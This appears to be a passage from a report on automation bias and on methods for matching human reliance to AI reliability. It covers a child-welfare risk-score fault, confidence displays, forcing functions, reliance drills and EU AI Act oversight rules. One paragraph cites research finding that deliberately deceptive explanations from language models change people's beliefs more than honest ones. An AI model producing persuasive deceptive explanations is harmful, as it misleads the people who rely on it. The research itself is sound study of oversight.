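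Whether clinicians accept an alert seems to depend more on repetition than on how long they have had the alert. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary-care clinicians in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*. Clinicians were less likely to accept reminders when they received more of them per visit and when more were repeats for the same patient. But the researchers found no sign that clinicians responded less to a newly introduced alert as time passed. This fits the idea that clinicians lose interest in alerts that tell them nothing new, and not simply in alerts they have seen before. The evidence is observational, however, and visits that produce many reminders may also involve sicker patients for whom some reminders are inappropriate.

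### A faulty score for child welfare

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports a case in which staff making decisions about children at risk were better at catching errors in a risk score than one would expect. Feedback on such decisions is slow and nobody can check the forecast at the time, so staff would be likely to miss most errors.

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a program to help call screeners at its child-protection hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to send for investigation. The program uses administrative records to estimate the risk that a child will end up in care or be reported again, and shows the screener a single score from 1 to 20. If the estimated risk of a child going into care is very high, the program labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the screener needs a supervisor's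 approval not to investigate.

A technical fault made some database queries wrongly return zeros, as if certain events in a family's history had never happened. Most of the displayed scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. The researchers later recalculated the scores the program should have shown. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the score was introduced, excluding cases in which the screeners had no choice.

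Screeners investigated 66 per cent of all cases the program labelled mandatory, but only 57 per cent of those it labelled that way by mistake. They were better at correcting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher, and around 30 per cent of the others. Social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others, so the screeners' extra concern seems to have been justified.

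#### How screeners could correct the score

The screeners had heard the call and could still open the original records. Even when the program's calculation contained a zero, the family's history remained in the county's database, so a screener could see earlier reports that the score had missed. Screeners looked at other information as a normal part of their work. On the *Royal Majesty*, Loran-C offered a similar independent check, but the officers treated it as a backup.

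The screeners had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues rightly ask whether people hired later would be as good at making them. A new screener who starts every case with the score may never learn to interpret the records well enough to question the score.

Scores that were too high may have been harder to correct because a screener has to be confident that nothing in the records is worrying, whereas she can correct a score that is too low by finding something that is. She may also think it worse to overlook a child in danger than to order an unnecessary visit. But the opposite pattern is possible in other work. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of judges in Maryland who received sentencing recommendations containing human errors. For violent offences, the judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly too lenient but discounted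 those that were too harsh.

#### Did the screeners notice the errors?

Screeners could have made these corrections without realising that a score was wrong. The true score reflects the records, so a screener who ignored the displayed score and relied on the records would make decisions closer to the true score than to the displayed one.

The screeners probably did not ignore the score altogether. After the program arrived, the investigation rate for cases that warranted the mandatory label rose from 58 to 71 per cent, although the overall rate stayed at about 45 per cent. Obedience to the label cannot fully explain this rise, because the rate also increased in cases that did not display it. Screeners were about equally likely to investigate these cases whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. Perhaps they learned from using the program to pay more attention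 to the kinds of history it weighted heavily, or something else changed at the same time.

Correcting individual cases did not reveal the fault either, and the county discovered it only some time after introducing the program. A screener who disagreed with a score had little reason to suspect a broken database query, because the score was a forecast and only one of several things she was supposed to consider. The program did not show her its inputs or explain the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that displaying the inputs might have exposed the false zeros, but might also have persuaded screeners that they did not need to open the records.

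#### The Post Office accounts

Independent information helps only if the person who has it can influence the decision. In Britain, a faulty accounting system showed money missing from local post offices, and the Post Office treated the figures as evidence of theft. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report that 736 of the people who ran these branches were wrongfully prosecuted. The system did not use AI, but Post Office managers made the familiar mistake of trusting its figures despite substantial evidence that they were wrong.

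Many of the accused knew the computer was wrong because they had taken nothing, but the organisation believed it. The organisation could count each conviction as further proof that the accounts were right, much as a hospital's records can seem to confirm a prediction that doctors have acted on. In Allegheny County, by contrast, call screeners could set aside a wrong score, either themselves or with a supervisor's approval, before anyone visited the family.

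## Methods for keeping reliance in line with reliability

Allegheny County's call screeners could correct a wrong score because they had access to the family's records and some freedom to disagree. Many users have neither, and researchers have tried many ways to help them. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviewed 96 publications on methods for matching trust to a system's capability. It found that studies often measured calibration in ways that made it hard to tell how well a method had worked.

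A method that reduces over-reliance can also increase under-reliance. Suppose it raises a user's accuracy by *g* percentage points when the advice is wrong and lowers it by *l* points when the advice is right. If the aid's reliability is *r*, her overall accuracy changes by

$$(1-r)\,g - r\,l$$

If a method raises users' accuracy by 20 percentage points when the aid's advice is wrong and lowers it by 5 points when the advice is right, it raises overall accuracy by 2.5 points with an aid that is right 70 per cent of the time. With an aid that is right 90 per cent of the time, the same method lowers overall accuracy by 2.5 points. It may still be worth using if accepting wrong advice does much more harm than rejecting right advice.

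### Showing users which advice to doubt

#### Stated confidence

An aid can display how likely each recommendation is to be right, so users know when to look more closely. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports a test with 131 students, who chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. An aid recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75 per cent of the time. About half the students also saw whether the aid was "somewhat" or "highly" confident.

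The confidence labels made no overall difference to accuracy, speed, workload or trust, although students did use them. When the aid was only somewhat confident, students rejected wrong advice more often but also accepted correct advice less often.

Users can waste accurate confidence information. Suppose an aid is highly confident in half of its recommendations, and is right in 90 per cent of those and 60 per cent of the rest. Suppose also that the user, working alone, is right 70 per cent of the time.

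| What she does | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Accepts all advice | 75% |
| Accepts confident advice and uses her own judgment on the rest | 80% |
| Accepts confident advice and always picks the other vehicle on the rest | 65% |

Pilots have made the mistake in the last row. The same paper describes an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter (2006) in which pilots dealt with ice on an aircraft. Those who saw the aid's current confidence showed less automation bias than those who knew only its overall reliability, but many of them said they disagreed with the aid whenever its confidence was low. Even the strategy in the second row fails if the cases that are hard for the aid are also hard for the user. If she were right on only 55 per cent of the low-confidence cases, she would do better to accept all of the advice.

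The confidence an AI displays may also be wrong. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) found that inaccurate confidence figures made people's reliance less appropriate and were hard to detect. Telling people how accurate the figures were helped them notice the inaccuracy, but they then rejected too much good advice, and their decisions did not improve.

#### Explanations

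An explanation could help users reject wrong advice by exposing a mistake in the aid's reasoning. In the vehicle experiment, a more detailed display showed which conditions the aid had considered, such as rain, and how it expected them to affect each vehicle. Students made faster and more accurate decisions with this display. They could compare the conditions the aid had considered with the map on the same screen, so they knew where to look for mistakes.

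Even this kind of display can make people too willing to agree. In two earlier experiments that the paper describes, more detail helped people accept right advice more than it helped them reject wrong advice. In a third, by Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), people with the more detailed display rejected less of the wrong advice and became worse at telling good advice from bad.

A persuasive explanation for wrong advice can lead to undeserved trust, a risk that *Explanations considered harmful* (Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, 2024) discusses as the "white box paradox". Language models make the problem harder because they can write a fluent argument for almost any answer. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) found that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often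 than honest ones did. Those explanations were meant to deceive, so they may be more persuasive than those of an aid that is merely mistaken.

An incorrect explanation can also do harm when the advice is right, because people learn its faulty reasoning and may keep using it without the aid. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) call this a misinformation effect in *Don't Be Fooled*.

Many users ignore explanations altogether. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (Marai, Baaden and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical prediction tool that displayed a gallery of the most similar earlier patients. The people who had helped build the tool liked this feature, but the wider audience neither used it nor saw its value. Marai and colleagues compare such users to people with a spam filter, who do not want to study it even when it fails. This is one team's experience, not a trial, but it suggests a problem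 with testing explanations only on volunteers who have been asked to read them.

#### Checking a sample of cases

An organisation can also measure the aid's reliability by having experts check a random sample of its recommendations. The main advantage is that many users can share the evidence. In the earlier calculation, a user who checked one case in ten needed about 430 cases to recognise a fall in reliability from 95 to 85 per cent. If 50 radiologists used the same aid and pooled their checks, each would need to handle only about nine cases.

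When a hospital checks a sample of the aid's cases for errors, the sample has to be random. If radiologists choose which cases to check, they will probably pick the ones that look odd and miss the plausible errors. The sample also has to include cases in which the aid gave no alert, or the hospital will learn about false alarms but not about missed tumours.

Even a good sample can miss a problem that affects few cases. Suppose an aid fails on images from one old scanner, which produces 2 per cent of the hospital's images. A random sample of 200 would include only about four of them. The hospital could check more images from each scanner, but only if somebody had thought that the scanner might cause errors. A radiologist also can't learn from a sample whether the aid is right about the image in front of her.

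### Making users think before they accept

Users can ignore information about an aid, so some designers change the decision procedure instead. One such change is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts a quick decision and prompts the user to think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

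#### Deciding first, asking or waiting

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such steps with a simulated AI that suggested how to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Participants saw a photograph of the meal and had to replace the ingredient that had the most carbohydrates. Some had to decide before they saw the suggestion, some had to click a button to see it, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it. Others saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, or had no AI. The researchers analysed data from 199 people, each of whom tried two of the designs.

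The AI identified the right ingredient in 75 per cent of meals. The table shows how often participants did. The last row is estimated from the other two.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Suggestion after a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (estimated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

The forcing steps more than tripled accuracy on meals where the AI was wrong. But people without AI still did much better on those meals, so most of the harm from wrong advice remained. The researchers found no clear difference between the three steps.

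Overall accuracy hardly changed, because participants seem to have lost about 5 points when the advice was right and gained 19 when it was wrong. If those figures held for other aids, the forcing steps would improve accuracy only when the aid was right less than about 79 per cent of the time. With an aid that was right 95 per cent of the time, they would lower accuracy by nearly 4 points. The estimated 5-point loss could be due to chance, so the threshold is very uncertain, but a step that helps with a mediocre aid may not help with an excellent one.

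Participants rated the designs with forcing steps as more complex than those without (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). The steps also helped people who enjoy demanding thinking more than people who do not, so they may be least useful to the employees most likely to accept advice without thinking.

#### Advice on request

When users must press a button to get advice, they can work without it if they don't need it. Nair, Gressel and colleagues (2025) report in *To Solicit or Not to Solicit?* that people who received assistance only on request engaged with it more critically and were less likely to be misled than people who received it without asking.

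This can work only if users sometimes choose not to ask. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) gave people six difficult questions about details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers chose questions that their language model almost always got wrong, and participants could always decline to answer.

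In one experiment, participants without AI said they did not know the answer in 32 per cent of cases. Participants who could request AI advice said this in 2 per cent of cases, because they requested advice on more than five of the six questions. In a later experiment, where the advice appeared automatically, the figures were 35 per cent without AI and 1 per cent with it. Participants answered correctly 11 per cent of the time with advice on request and 7 per cent with automatic advice, compared with 28 per cent for people without AI in the first experiment.

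These experiments recruited people separately, so the difference between the two ways of receiving advice is uncertain. They are also an extreme case, since an aid that is nearly always wrong would soon lose its users if they saw the correct answers. But they suggest that a button offers little protection when people don't know the answer and the AI always has one.

Financial incentives helped somewhat. When participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten for each wrong one, they requested advice for 4.5 questions on average, compared with 5.3 without the incentives, and declined to answer in 8 per cent of cases, compared with 2 per cent. An employer could similarly make "I don't know" an acceptable answer, for example by not requiring staff to fill in every field of a form.

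#### Written reasons

Designers can also slow users down when they accept advice. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tested this in a university data science course. Students wrote a short proposal for a data analysis, and OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 suggested eight revisions. Four were sound, but the researchers had made the other four flawed, for example by having the model invent a theory with false references or recommend irrelevant data.

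In the main comparison, 129 students accepted or rejected each suggestion, and some of them also had to justify every decision in writing.

| | No reasons required | Reasons required |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted flawed suggestions | 65% | 41% |
| Accepted sound suggestions | 81% | 86% |

This is better than a general fall in acceptance because the students became more accurate at telling sound suggestions from flawed ones. A method that reduces over-reliance without increasing under-reliance is useful however reliable the aid is. Even so, about a third of the suggestions accepted by students who gave reasons were flawed. Tao and colleagues found that many of the written reasons were superficial and that some students lacked the knowledge to recognise the flaws.

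The students had just written the proposals, so they probably had a better idea of what belonged in them than a doctor has of what is wrong with a new patient. They also made only eight decisions. Tao and colleagues cite a report that some Australian instructors require 50 to 75 words of justification for every AI output. Under that rule, an office worker who handled 100 recommendations a day would have to write at least 5,000 words daily, and would probably soon start reusing earlier reasons. It seems more practical to require reasons only for decisions that are hard to reverse.

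### Preparing users for errors

#### Training that includes failures

Seeing an aid fail may affect people more than being told that it can. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people supervise a simulated process with an aid that diagnosed faults. All were told that the aid could be wrong, but only some experienced its failures during training. That group later checked more of the relevant information before accepting a diagnosis, though still not all of it. The experiment was too small to show whether the training also led people to accept fewer wrong diagnoses. In the later spacecraft experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, though, fewer people followed a wrong diagnosis if they had seen an early error.

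Training with failures can also make people distrust an aid they already use too little. In *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024), 234 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with help from an AI that was right in eight of every ten cases. Between two sets of ten reviews, most participants worked through eight more, with feedback, to practise finding mistakes in the AI's advice and in the words it highlighted as explanations. The AI was wrong on half of these eight. A control group judged the same eight reviews without the exercise or feedback.

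The exercise did not improve people's estimates of the AI's reliability or their reliance on it. Among those who did it, accuracy fell from 67 to 63 per cent. When their own first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they adopted its answer 30 per cent of the time, down from 38. They also became slightly worse at resisting wrong advice.

He and colleagues suggest that early exposure to the AI's weaknesses made people underestimate it. This is plausible, but people already underestimated it before the exercise, when they thought it was right on about six reviews in ten. They needed a reason to accept more advice, and the exercise showed them eight examples, of which the AI got only half right. It is also unclear how much of the decline the exercise caused, because the researchers found no significant difference between the groups in how much their reliance changed.

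Employers should find out whether staff rely on an aid too much or too little before choosing a training course. They should also tell staff how often the errors shown in the course occur in normal use. The comparison of West Point cadets with the public does not settle whether such training works.

#### Reliance drills

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes testing people during their normal work. In a reliance drill, an organisation secretly plants a mistake in an aid's output to see whether the user rejects it. These drills resemble phishing simulations, in which a company sends its employees fake scam emails.

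In one example, doctors use a language model to draft replies to patients. In about one email in 1,000, the system inserts a small but important medical error. If a doctor tries to send the email with the error still in it, the system blocks it and tells her what she missed. Doctors who keep missing errors might have to take a course, and if many doctors miss them, the hospital might add more checks or stop using the aid.

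Drills with planted errors could also show how many real errors go unnoticed, which is otherwise very difficult to find out. If doctors catch 60 of 100 planted errors, their detection rate is about 60 per cent. If they also report 30 real errors over the same period, the aid probably made about 50, and about 20 went unnoticed. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones.

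The drills would measure the average detection rate of a hospital's doctors much more precisely than the rate of any one doctor. A doctor who writes 50 emails a day would face about 12 drills in a year. If she passed nine, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45 to 90 per cent, so it would be unfair to discipline her on that evidence. A hospital with 100 such doctors would have about 1,200 results and could estimate their average rate quite precisely.

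Airports already do something similar with baggage screeners. Software inserts false images of weapons or explosives into X-ray pictures of real bags, and the system tells screeners when they have flagged or missed a false image. This measures how well screeners detect threats and gives them practice with objects they might otherwise never see. It may also help them stay alert, since *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) found that people miss far more targets when targets are rare.

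Reliance drills are harder to run than airport screening tests that use false images of threats. Almost every threat a screener sees is false, so she gets feedback on nearly all of her misses, while a doctor would get feedback only on the planted errors. The drill also makes the doctor's own aid give her bad advice, whereas an X-ray machine doesn't label bags as safe. If she isn't told afterwards that the error was planted, she may conclude that the aid is worse than it is. A missed false image is harmless once the system reveals it, but a doctor might remember and use planted medical information even if the email is never sent out.

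Hunter and colleagues recognise many of these risks. They would let doctors suspend drills in an emergency, and would run nuclear command drills only in separate training, never on working systems. They also warn that staff might become anxious, distrust the aid too much or switch to unmonitored AI tools. They outline a trial in which at least 150 medical students would answer questions without AI, with AI, or with AI and one or two drills. Drills are a promising way to measure over-reliance, but no one has yet tested whether they reduce it.

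### Restoring trust after a noticed error

The methods described so far mostly aim to reduce over-reliance. Under-reliance occurs when a user stops using an aid after an error, even though it still performs better than she does. The organisation can then explain the error, apologise for it or show that its cause is gone.

An explanation of an error is useful if it helps the user predict when the error will recur, as with the laboratory technician's blurred images. But in the camouflage experiments at Fort Sill, explaining why the aid might err increased users' reliance on it even when more reliance was unwarranted. A vague explanation may mainly lead users to excuse the aid's errors.

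Apologies have had mixed results in research, which has mostly been on robots. *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015) had 319 people follow a robot guide through a virtual office, where it made a mistake and later offered to lead them out in an emergency. Apologizing or promising to do better restored trust if the robot did so when asking people to follow it again, but not if it did so immediately after the mistake. *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023) tested apologies, denials, explanations and promises from a robot co-worker that made repeated mistakes. None fully restored people's view of the robot as trustworthy, and denials worked worst.

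An apology from a machine doesn't make its next error less likely, so it isn't obvious that it should restore trust. In the emergency, people who were persuaded to follow the robot had no new evidence that it knew the way. A successful apology can therefore lead people who were right to distrust a machine to rely on it too much.

Users have a better reason to return to an aid if they are shown that the fault is gone, but confirming this through their own use may take a long time. Suppose a company says it has raised an aid's reliability from 80 to 95 per cent, and a user gives this claim a 50 per cent chance of being true. She would need about 18 correct recommendations in a row to reach odds of 20 to 1 that it is true, and a single error would cancel about eight of them. The company could help by testing the repaired aid on 200 cases that it had not used to make the repair. It should find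 about 10 errors if the claim is true and about 40 if reliability is still 80 per cent.

Control over the result can also make people willing to use an algorithm again. Marai and colleagues cite research by Dietvorst and colleagues showing that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output, even slightly. Allowing only small changes can work well when the algorithm is better than the user, because such changes cannot do much damage, but they also cannot correct a large error.

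### Does better calibration lead to better decisions?

Much of this work assumes that people will make better decisions if their trust matches the aid's reliability. Tatasciore and Loft (2025), in *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice*, tested this assumption with another vehicle-management task. When their trust was inappropriate, some participants received a message telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. These messages did not make people more accurate at accepting or rejecting advice. A display that showed more of the aid's reasoning improved accuracy and made decisions faster.

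A user can know exactly how reliable an aid is and still accept all of its errors. If the aid is more accurate than she is and she cannot tell which recommendations are wrong, her best policy is to accept every recommendation. Knowing how reliable the aid is helps her decide whether to use it, but she needs information about the individual case to catch an error.

Changing people's trust in an aid may also have little effect on their behaviour. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes two experiments with an aid for judging possible collisions. In both, people's trust in the aid correlated fairly weakly with their compliance with its advice. Performance improved when instructions explained which features of the task the aid used, but not when confidence estimates appeared next to each recommendation.

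Liu examined a tutorial designed to correct people's views of their own ability, using data from 249 people who solved logic problems with AI advice. Among those who had misjudged their scores before the tutorial, the average error fell from 1.67 to 1.14. But the tutorial did not clearly change how often people were right when the advice was wrong. The estimated effect was a loss of 1.4 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from a loss of 8.9 to a gain of 6.0, so a modest benefit remains possible.

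The improvement in self-assessment may be partly regression to the mean, because people selected for badly misjudging one score will tend to misjudge the next one less, even without a tutorial. The tutorial also addressed how well people judged themselves rather than the AI, so its results are only indirect evidence about calibrated trust.

#### Resisting all advice

Liu also compared 244 people who judged art with the 223 health professionals from the diagnostic study mentioned earlier, who judged skin conditions. The AI was wrong in 5 of the 24 cases in each study.

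| | Art | Skin conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on cases with wrong advice, before seeing it | 51% | 51% |
| Accuracy on the same cases after seeing it | 34% | 44% |
| Adopted right advice after a wrong first answer (RAIR) | 31% | 10% |
| Kept a right first answer against wrong advice (RSR) | 67% | 85% |

The health professionals lost less accuracy to wrong advice than the people judging art did, because they changed their answers less often. Neither group shows much sign of telling good advice from bad. The health professionals abandoned a right answer for wrong advice about 15 per cent of the time and a wrong answer for right advice 10 per cent of the time. The people judging art did so 33 and 31 per cent of the time.

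In Liu's art study, people who did better when the advice was wrong tended to do worse when it was right (r = −.42). This trade-off was weaker among the health professionals, perhaps because they took so little advice of either kind. An employer who tested staff only on planted errors would give the best marks to someone who ignored the aid completely. Reliance drills should therefore also measure how often people accept good advice, ideally in cases where their own first answer was wrong.

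### What the rules require

Governments have started to write some of these methods into rules. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, says states should train the people who use or approve the use of military AI. The training should help them understand a system's capabilities and limitations and reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration isn't legally binding, and it doesn't specify what the training should contain or how a state should show that the training works.

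The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it does not cover systems used only for military purposes. Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and law enforcement. Providers must design these systems so that the people who oversee them can understand their limits, stay aware of possible automation bias, interpret their output, and disregard or override it. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

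These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as those for hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

The evidence gives little reason to expect much from an on-screen warning or an hour of training, which a company might use to try to meet the duty on automation bias. Participants in the spacecraft experiment knew that the aid could be wrong, and the physicians in Pakistan had completed 20 hours of training on language models, yet people in both studies followed wrong advice. The duty to let people disregard the output is more useful, but only if they have other information to judge it by and enough time to do so.

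Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example from camera footage. With some exceptions for police and border authorities, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Separate confirmation keeps the second person from relying on the first person's judgment, but both can still make the same mistake if they compare the same blurred image with the same photograph.
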